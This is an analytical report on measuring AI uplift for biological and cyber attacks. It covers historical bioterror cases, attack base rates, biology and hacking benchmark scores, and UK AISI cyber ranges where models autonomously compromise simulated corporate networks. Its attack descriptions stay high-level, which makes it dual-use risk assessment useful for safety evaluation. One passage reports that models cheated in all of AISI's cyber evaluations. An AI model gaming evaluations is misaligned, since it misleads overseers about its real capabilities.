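Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, came closest to having everything that a biological attack seems to require. It had members with scientific training and between $0.5 billion and $2 billion in today's money. Righetti reports that it spent about $60 million of this on weapons of mass destruction. In the early 1990s it tried several times to produce and release biological agents, but nobody is known to have died as a result. Its chemical weapons were deadlier. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, though this still fell short of the cult's plan. David Manheim told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin, which the attackers ended up leaking from punctured plastic bags.

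Intent and money were not enough, but it is less clear what else the cult needed. Its scientists had little experience of the particular work they attempted, which suggests that they lacked skill. They also worked in secret for a leader with grandiose plans, in a group that valued devotion over competence, so poor organisation may also have contributed. A capable AI model might have corrected some of their technical mistakes, but it is harder to see how it would have fixed the cult's organisation. We cannot tell from one failed programme how much each of these problems mattered.

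The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died in 2008, before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, one man with decades of experience and legitimate access to a specialist laboratory killed people with a biological weapon, which Aum had failed to do despite its wealth. The letters were not an attempt at mass murder on the scale Aum intended, and *Going Viral* suggests that their purpose was at least partly to spread fear and disruption.

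In terms of Zhang's attributes, Aum had plenty of money and organisation but little relevant knowledge, while the suspected sender of the letters had the knowledge and needed hardly any money. Neither resembles the attacker most often discussed in debates about AI, a novice with a modest budget who gets very good advice from a chatbot. Such attackers did not exist before capable chatbots, so the historical record has no cases of them.

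### State programmes and tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence at George Mason University, gives the most developed explanation of why biological weapons are hard to make. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares state programmes and argues that money, equipment and written instructions explain less of their results than people usually assume. The important knowledge is tacit and often belongs to a whole team, so it is easily lost when staff leave or a project moves. Management also matters, because a programme does not build up skill if its staff cannot talk to one another.

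Her most striking example is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. Righetti takes spending estimates from her book: $35 billion for the Soviet programme, $700 million for the American one, $80 million for Iraq's and $30 million for South Africa's. The Soviet Union spent about 50 times as much as the United States, but by her account it got much less for its money than that ratio suggests. Secrecy kept specialists isolated from one another. When the programme moved one production process to a new site, the staff there took years to make it work, although they had the documents and help from experienced colleagues.

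This is good evidence that access to information is not enough to make a programme succeed, and it supports caution about high scores on written biology tests. Whether it applies to a terrorist today is debatable. States wanted reliable weapons in military quantities, whereas an individual might need only one small-scale success. But an individual has none of a state's staff or facilities, although commercial suppliers now do some of the work that those programmes had to do themselves. Righetti notes that a 2015 World Health Organization report and Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about how hard the practical work is, and that many experts still consider it difficult despite better technology.

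Her account also gives a reason to worry about AI that a focus on manual skill would miss. Secrecy harmed these programmes partly because it cut people off from others who could have helped them. A good enough model could advise a secret group without the group having to recruit anyone, unless the developer's monitoring caught them. But if Ouagrham-Gormley is right about how people learn this work, a model could not replace years of working with experienced colleagues. Researchers can test whether it could with volunteers in a laboratory, but they cannot settle the question from history.

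The Soviet programme also shows that the historical record can be incomplete. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992. Foreign governments had suspicions, but for most of two decades the public record contained almost nothing about the largest biological weapons programme in history. Small groups that try quietly and give up would be even easier to miss. The number of known attempts is therefore a minimum, and so is any estimate of N × a based on it.

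### The case for intent

Other researchers put more weight on what attackers want. *Going Viral* rates both motive and capability for each type of group, but its discussion of the COVID-19 pandemic focuses mainly on motive. A group that fights for a territory or a people would risk infecting its own supporters if it released a contagious disease, and the pandemic made that danger obvious. Apocalyptic cults and some extremists who want to destroy modern society do not have this problem, but such groups are rare, and those with real ability are rarer. In the 1970s, the Chicago group RISE wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists, but it had nothing like the means to do so.

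About 17% of the incidents in POICN involved what *Going Viral* calls idiosyncratic motives, such as a personal grudge or a delusion, rather than a political programme. One study of people with these motives found that they mostly attack individuals, and that 27 of 51 cases involved contaminated food or products. Those attacks do not require an epidemic, so the perpetrators would gain little from learning how to start one.

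The historical cases support both the view that skill is the main barrier to biological attacks and the view that intent is. RISE and Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale but could not do it with biology, which points to skill. The Soviet Union had biological weapons but never used them in a mass attack, and the Rajneeshees and the sender of the anthrax letters stopped far short of mass killing, which points to intent. The 0.02% figure doesn't settle the question either. Terrorists choose guns and bombs over biological weapons because they suit their aims and are easier to use, so a count of attacks can't show whether biological attacks are rare because few people are able to carry them out or because few want to.

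### What the counts can support

Chance limits what anyone can learn from a small number of events. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the uncertainty in a count grows roughly with its square root, so it is a much larger fraction of a small count than of a large one. The table applies this to the counts above. The figure for destructive cyber attacks is invented, to show what a plausible small number would imply.

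| Event | Recorded | Yearly rate, allowing for chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware breaches in the Verizon collection | About 10,500 in about a year | 10,300 to 10,700 |
| Terrorist attacks with biological weapons | 38 in 50 years | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Highly destructive cyber attacks (invented) | 5 in 10 years | 0.16 to 1.2 |
| Mass-casualty terrorist attack with a contagious agent | 0 in 50 years | 0 to 0.06 |

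For ransomware, chance adds little uncertainty, and most of the uncertainty comes from unreported cases. For small biological attacks, disagreement over definitions adds more uncertainty than chance does. For attacks that cause an epidemic, the record gives only an upper limit on how often such attacks occur. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in a report cited by Righetti that checking forecasts of such rare events against the past reveals little about the forecasts' accuracy.

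Yearly counts also make changes visible. Losses that victims reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while complaints rose by only 27%, so most of the growth came from larger losses per complaint. The effect of AI would be hard to find in these totals, though. Losses grew by between 21% and 64% each year, so an extra ten percentage points from AI in one year would have gone unnoticed.

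More specific measures help, but changes in them can also have several explanations. Verizon reports that exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches, while stolen credentials such as passwords, previously the most common, fell to 13%. We might expect this shift if AI were making flaws easier to exploit, but slower repairs would also produce it. Organisations fixed only 26% of the most serious known flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in November 2025, so they cannot reflect the models released in 2026.

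### Destructive cyber attacks are also rare

The comparison so far has been uneven, because it set common cyber crime against the worst kind of biological attack. The cyber events that matter most for catastrophic risk are also rare. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in 2017, and it spread from Ukraine around the world, causing damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. It clearly passes the billion-dollar threshold in California's SB-53. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off more than 200,000 customers but lasted only a few hours, and it would not qualify. Few attacks would, and the number depends on which damage estimates are used. If researchers agreed on five in ten years, the true rate could be anywhere from one every six years to more than one a year.

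Even with a hundred thousand ordinary break-ins on record, the FBI's complaints and Verizon's breaches are almost no help in estimating how often a state will choose to black out a city. It is also uncertain why such attacks are rare. State services may hold back because they fear retaliation, criminals because destruction earns them nothing, and amateurs because they lack the skill. When Murray and colleagues asked nine experts how AI would change one of their cyber scenarios, the experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Still, a long record of attacks might have been expected to pin down those three quantities.

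Even in this extreme range, the historical record is somewhat more informative for cyber attacks than for biological ones. Investigators have reconstructed several destructive cyber attacks in detail, and many of the early steps, such as getting into a network and gaining control of more machines, are the same as in ordinary crime. Data on common intrusions are therefore useful for studying some of the steps in a rare destructive attack. Small and large biological attacks have much less in common. Contaminating a salad bar involves few of the steps needed to cause an epidemic, so even a complete count of small biological attacks would be of little use in estimating the chance of a very large one.

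## Benchmark scores in cybersecurity and biology

Records of past attacks contain little about models released this year, so developers test the models directly. Benchmarks are the cheapest way to do this, and because every model is given the same tasks, anyone can compare results across companies and over time. A hacking score is usually the percentage of tasks a model completed by acting on a computer system, while a biology score is usually the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

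### Hacking puzzles and real software flaws

Cybench's 40 puzzles come from four hacking competitions. Each puzzle contains a hidden flag, a short string of text that a player can read only after solving the puzzle. The tester puts the model in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and lets it run commands until it finds the flag or runs out of attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model can run system commands and Python programs and submit up to three answers. In this set-up, a program marks an answer correct if it contains the flag, so nobody has to judge how the model found it.

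In a simple invented puzzle, someone has hidden a flag in a text file by shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The model opens the file, writes a short program that tries all 25 shifts, and submits the only result that makes sense. Real Cybench puzzles are much harder and involve modern cryptography, websites, digital forensics, and working out what a program does without its source code.

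Scores on the Cybench puzzles have risen quickly. According to *CT0* (2026), a paper about a small security model, the best systems went from solving under 20% of a 33-puzzle subset to over 80% in two years. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% on the 35 puzzles Anthropic ran in April 2026. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 89%. Anthropic treats Cybench as saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. Its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 lists four other cyber tests and leaves Cybench out.

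In the cyber risk estimates discussed earlier, Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which is named after the bounties companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They estimated risk for the best models of the time and for a model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks, and the second estimate was significantly higher. Models have now reached that level on Cybench, so it cannot measure further progress.

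The newer benchmarks mostly use flaws in real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes about fifteen cyber tests, among them these:

- CyberGym has 1,507 past flaws. The model gets a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash, and the crash counts only if the repaired version of the program survives the same input.
- CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws. OpenAI runs 34 of them without telling the model what the flaw is or showing it the source code.
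- ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn partial credit on a ladder of 16 abilities, and the top one is running the attacker's own code.
- ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the core of the Linux operating system and ordinary programs. Only running the attacker's own code counts as success.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, consists of longer scenarios that a model has to complete from start to finish.

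### Biology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions about practical laboratory problems, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, explain that the test's creators wanted questions that nobody could answer with an internet search. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

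In the usual format, a question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. Here is an invented example about baking. A class mixes yeast, sugar and water in a flask, and no bubbles appear. Which of these could explain it: the water was boiling, the yeast was ten years old, the flask had a blue label, or the class used brown sugar instead of white? A model that picks only the boiling water gets no credit, because old yeast could also be the cause.

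This marking rule is one reason the expert scores look so low. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each of seven statements correctly gets the whole question right only 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time. At 92% per statement, the score is 56%. The experts (21.1%) and the best model (56.4%) scored close to these figures on the text questions in *Beam Model Technical Report*. So a model that scores more than two and a half times as high as the experts may be only moderately better at judging individual statements.

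LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses multiple-choice questions to test general laboratory research skills, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. In one part, models must find mistakes that were inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that the inserted mistakes resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

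The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, designed partly to help developers remove such knowledge from models. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. They consider VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, both of which they judged largely saturated by June 2025. On most public biology benchmarks, models scored below human experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by June 2025.

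### The latest scores

Most of the August figures in the table below come from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which collected the best published results. The biology figures come from the Beam report, which compared 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download). The leading companies' closed models may well score higher.

| Benchmark | Best score | Date | For comparison |
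|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 of the 40 puzzles | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview) | April 2026 | Saturated |
| CyberGym | 83.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | August 2026 | Essentially saturated |
| CVE-Bench | 93% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | August 2026 | Little room left |
| ExploitBench | About 70% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) | August 2026 | Some room left |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 35% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | August 2026 | Maximum is probably 60–70% |
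| CyScenarioBench | 36.7% (Claude Mythos 5) | June 2026 | Much room left |
| VCT, text questions | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | November 2026 | Experts scored 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% (Beam) | November 2026 | The median expert scored below 31% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | November 2026 | Biologists with doctorates averaged below 14% |
| WMDP, chemistry part | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) | November 2026 | Guessing gives 25% |

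The Human Pathogen test has 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous organisms, and World-Class Biology has 96 research questions with free-text answers.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100% because some tasks are faulty. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a model to run its own code, so a score of 35% is about half of what is possible. CyberGym's instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw described. A model that crashes the program another way fails the task, though that crash might be just as useful to an attacker. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time.

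Scores also depend on how testers run the benchmark, so a percentage means very little without its test settings. Mythos Preview's 100% on Cybench is based on single attempts at whole puzzles. The CT0 paper splits the puzzles into 171 guided subtasks, gives the model one short attempt at each, and reports 56.1% for its strongest comparison model. The Beam developers scored WMDP by checking which answer letter a model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first, which probably explains why their scores look low for a test that was nearly saturated in 2025.

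Saturated benchmarks still show that a model has at least a certain level of skill, and they can track small or cheap models that are catching up. The CT0 paper used the Cybench subtasks to measure the progress of a model with only four billion parameters. But saturated benchmarks cannot rank the leading models. After Mythos Preview came out, some people argued that it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, since the two had similar scores on several tests. Some of those tests were nearly saturated, and some of the scores came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. When Epoch AI combined the tests, including newer ones that were not saturated, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three.

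In cybersecurity, the harder tests that replaced saturated ones are closer to real attacks, but most of the harder biology tests still consist of questions. One exception is ABC-Bench, also from SecureBio, in which a model uses software tools to do computer-based parts of biological work. Three of the 13 open-weight models in the Beam report passed every scored attempt at one ABC-Bench design task. Each task has only ten targets, though, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

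### From a test task to a real operation

| | Hacking benchmark | Biology benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | A flag, a crash or a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Selected statements or a written explanation |
| Who judges success | Mostly the computer, which shows whether the attack worked | An answer key written by experts, or AI models applying the experts' marking notes |
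| Length | Minutes to hours, sometimes hundreds of commands | Usually one answer, about work that takes months |
| Defender | Almost always absent | Absent, as are suppliers' checks |
| Physical materials | None needed, in the test or in the attack | None in the test, but essential in reality |
| Who does the remaining steps | The model, if someone lets it continue, or a hacker at a keyboard | A person in a laboratory |

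Solving an ExploitGym task means doing on a test machine roughly what an attacker would do to a victim's machine, while a correct answer to a VCT question is advice that someone still has to turn into laboratory work.

The hacking tests also leave out much of what a real attack involves. Most give the model a known flaw, while a real attacker has to find one. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Results from real software are mixed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. ExploitGym also switches off the software's standard protections, although ExploitBench leaves them on. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that the company's tests had no realistic corporate network, no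 monitoring software and no defenders who respond. Multi-step network tests cover some of these gaps.

The Meta report also allows a rough check on whether knowledge questions predict practical ability, because Meta gave the same four open-weight models both kinds of test. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the cyber part of WMDP and lowest on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on the first and highest on the second.

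| Model | WMDP, cyber part | Cybench, ten attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 25.0% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 27.5% |

Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the Cybench scores differ by at most four puzzles. On a third test, in which models attacked ten practice machines with hints, Llama completed the most steps on average, though no model took over any of the machines. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a good quiz score means practical ability. The equivalent check in biology requires people in a laboratory.

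### Do cyber scores say anything about risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many papers wrongly treat a solved task as direct evidence of risk. Misuse is more likely to work with a model that scores well, but criminals also care whether the model saves money, lets them attack many victims at once, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it lets them do something new.

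Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models have written convincing emails since at least late 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web addresses. This suggests that phishers were limited more by a lack of places to host their fake pages than by the quality of their emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the models, and their data end in 2024.

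Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 neutrally phrased requests of the sort a hacker might make during an attack and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied at least 90% of the time and gave correct answers 33% to 55% of the time. Despite these figures, they judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks or let experts run many more of them.

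This is still a good argument against treating a score as a risk level, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda's rating applies to models from 2024, and they said that much better results from an open-weight model would worry them more. The usual reply is that broad testing gives early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that their framework probably misses important factors, but answer that researchers cannot test everything and must choose what to test. The early-warning argument looks stronger now than in 2025, because anyone who had waited for evidence of widespread misuse before testing hacking ability would have missed most of the rise in Cybench scores.

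### Epoch AI's criticism of biology tests

Ho and Berg reviewed the published biology tests of eight AI developers and found, as Anterola and colleagues did, that the tests barely measure the physical side of the work. People who doubt that chatbots make bioterrorism more likely point to the need for hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, both part of that physical side, so they can accept every score in the table above without changing their minds.

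People can put much of their tacit knowledge into words, such as what probably went wrong when an experiment fails, and VCT was an attempt to test that kind of knowledge. A high VCT score should therefore matter to someone who thinks the barrier is practical know-how in general. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. But if Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the most important knowledge belongs to teams that have worked together for years, questions put to a single model will not test it, however well virologists write them.

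Public benchmarks made up about 40% of the biology tests that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg could say little about most of the other tests because companies published few details. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%. The report did not explain whether scores could go above 100%. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biology tests.

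Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but companies could publish the range of possible scores without that risk. Ho and Berg add that companies have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result means more work and more restrictions.

Cyber tests can be secret too. Irregular does not publish its challenges, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. But outsiders have more ways to check cyber results. Epoch AI recalculated most of its ExploitBench scores from public records of the test runs, and it confirmed with Irregular that different companies' CyScenarioBench scores were comparable.

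### Whether a low score is reassuring

Ho and Berg think that a low biology score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. They supported Anthropic's decision to add safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help amateurs. A low score on hacking tests is less reassuring, mainly because attackers can retry easily and see at once whether something worked.

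The hacker in the earlier example, with a 10% chance per attempt, would probably succeed within 20 attempts. If a novice in a laboratory needs correct advice on five separate problems and the model is right half the time, the chance that all five answers are right is about 3%. The novice cannot tell which ones are wrong, and finding out may take weeks for each. A moderately accurate model can therefore be useful to a hacker but nearly useless to a novice biologist. The difference shrinks if a model fails the same hacking tasks every time, since retrying then does not help. Meta deals with this by counting a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

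Low hacking scores may also reflect the test set-up. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that good software for running tools and planning work improves a model's results more than moving to the next model generation does. Meta gave its models only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. The Beam developers, whose model solved none of Irregular's expert-level challenges, acknowledge that better supporting software could raise its score significantly. Biology questions are less likely to underestimate a model in this way, because most need only a single answer.

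Refusals can lower scores in both domains. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a puzzle without trying to, which may partly explain why it solved none of Cybench's hard puzzles. VCT counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that refuses a task it could do is less safe than one that can't do it, particularly if people can download the model and retrain it to comply. Meta did not test gpt-oss-120b after such retraining.

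A reassuring hacking score can also become outdated quickly. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* put all 18 models it tested below its early-warning line for cyber attacks, but could not rule out that most were above the line for biological and chemical risks. Nine months later, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle Anthropic gave it.

For biology, the bigger problem is that few current models score low. All 13 open-weight models in the Beam report beat the expert reference score of 31% on the Human Pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. Low scores are now more common on the hardest hacking tests. In the same report, the best open-weight models solved 31 of Irregular's 50 challenges, and only one model solved the single expert-level challenge.

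## Cyber ranges and AI agents on live systems

Most hacking benchmarks test one skill at a time. Breaking into a company takes many skills in sequence, and a model that can exploit a flaw when someone points to it may still get lost in an unfamiliar network. Testers use cyber ranges to find out whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges because the public hacking puzzles it had been adapting were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that real networks have.

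### How a range test works

Anterola and colleagues used an AISI range called The Last Ones as a stand-in for hacking ability. It is a 32-step corporate network with about 20 computers on four subnets (separate sections of the network). Experts planted weaknesses in it that lead from one step to the next. The model has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

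The model starts inside the network and runs commands on a computer with standard hacking tools until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget, usually 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is more text than a model can read at once, so the testers' software condenses older parts of the record during the run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones to track progress. AISI usually gives a model ten runs, then reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs reached the end.

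AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full test run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs cost less than $1,000. A whole biological attack can't be rehearsed repeatedly in this way without making the weapon.

### Results on AISI's ranges

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April 2026 and was the first model to finish it. The table also includes two later ranges: Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and Zero Energy, a better-protected company network.

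| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
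| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good models would quite often score 3 and 6 by chance. The Kimi K3 result matters even though it is a single success, because anyone can download that model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government evaluators ran the test together.

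Small gains in reliability on each step greatly raise the chance of finishing all 32. If the steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of passing each one to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60%. But the steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular points. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

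A failed run can also be misleading. In April, Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A model that stops halfway may still help a hacker who can do the next step by hand. The number of finished runs measures what the model does alone, which could be much less than what a person could do with it.

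Models may also get credit for something other than hacking. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the run records to know what a high score means.

### How fast the task length is growing

AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, too few to measure a trend, so its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a separate set of self-contained hacking tasks. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates on short and long tasks to calculate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

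AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h is the task length, h₀ is its starting value, t is the time in months and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means that task length grows 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering.

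Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend because the tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

These results come from a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models, and because without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. The limit makes a large difference. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would take about 29 months to get from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 20 hours, yet Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Mythos Preview had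 40 times as many tokens and finished the range in 30% of attempts, while the task lengths assume an 80% success rate. A task length is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget and success rate.

Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete also does not necessarily double the risk. Suppose a typical break-in takes 20 hours of skilled work. A model that improves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks still leaves nearly all of that work to the attacker, so p might barely change. A model that improves from 10 hours to 20 could do the whole job, which could raise p a great deal.

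### A range with no planted route

The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI also warned in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

AISI's hardened cyber range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security.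 Administrators use a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software automatically checks the machines for malicious activity. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models found routes that its staff had not intentionally created. They also developed and tested their own techniques, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

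GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models never did. This shows that the Astra models are good enough for this network, but not how much harder a network would have to be to stop them.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. No person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to correct this error and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

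In other respects, Zero Energy may have been harder to break into than a real network, because it had no old, forgotten systems or staff who make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He also said that the range may be more secure than many real networks, and he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. AISI tested only one network, so this is an expert's judgement about typical security.

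### Real software and human competitors

Real software, unlike an exercise with planted weaknesses, is not guaranteed to contain a flaw to find. The 18 flaws that AI systems found in real software during DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge are therefore good evidence that the ability to find flaws carries over from exercises to real code. The systems produced fewer than 18 patches, and attackers could still discover any flaw left unrepaired. The competition did not test whether anyone could use these flaws against an organisation's live systems.

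Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, also has a more realistic test called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. The improvement is more gradual than the jump from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy, and it is probably a better guide to how the models would do against varied targets.

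In July 2026 AISI had several models search its own research platform for settings that would let an intruder in. The models worked on a staging copy, used for trying out changes, which had the same detection systems and defences as the real platform. Every model found something worth fixing. Like a range test, the work required combining several techniques into one attack. But AISI had invited the models in to list weaknesses, so they had much less to overcome than an intruder who must stay hidden.

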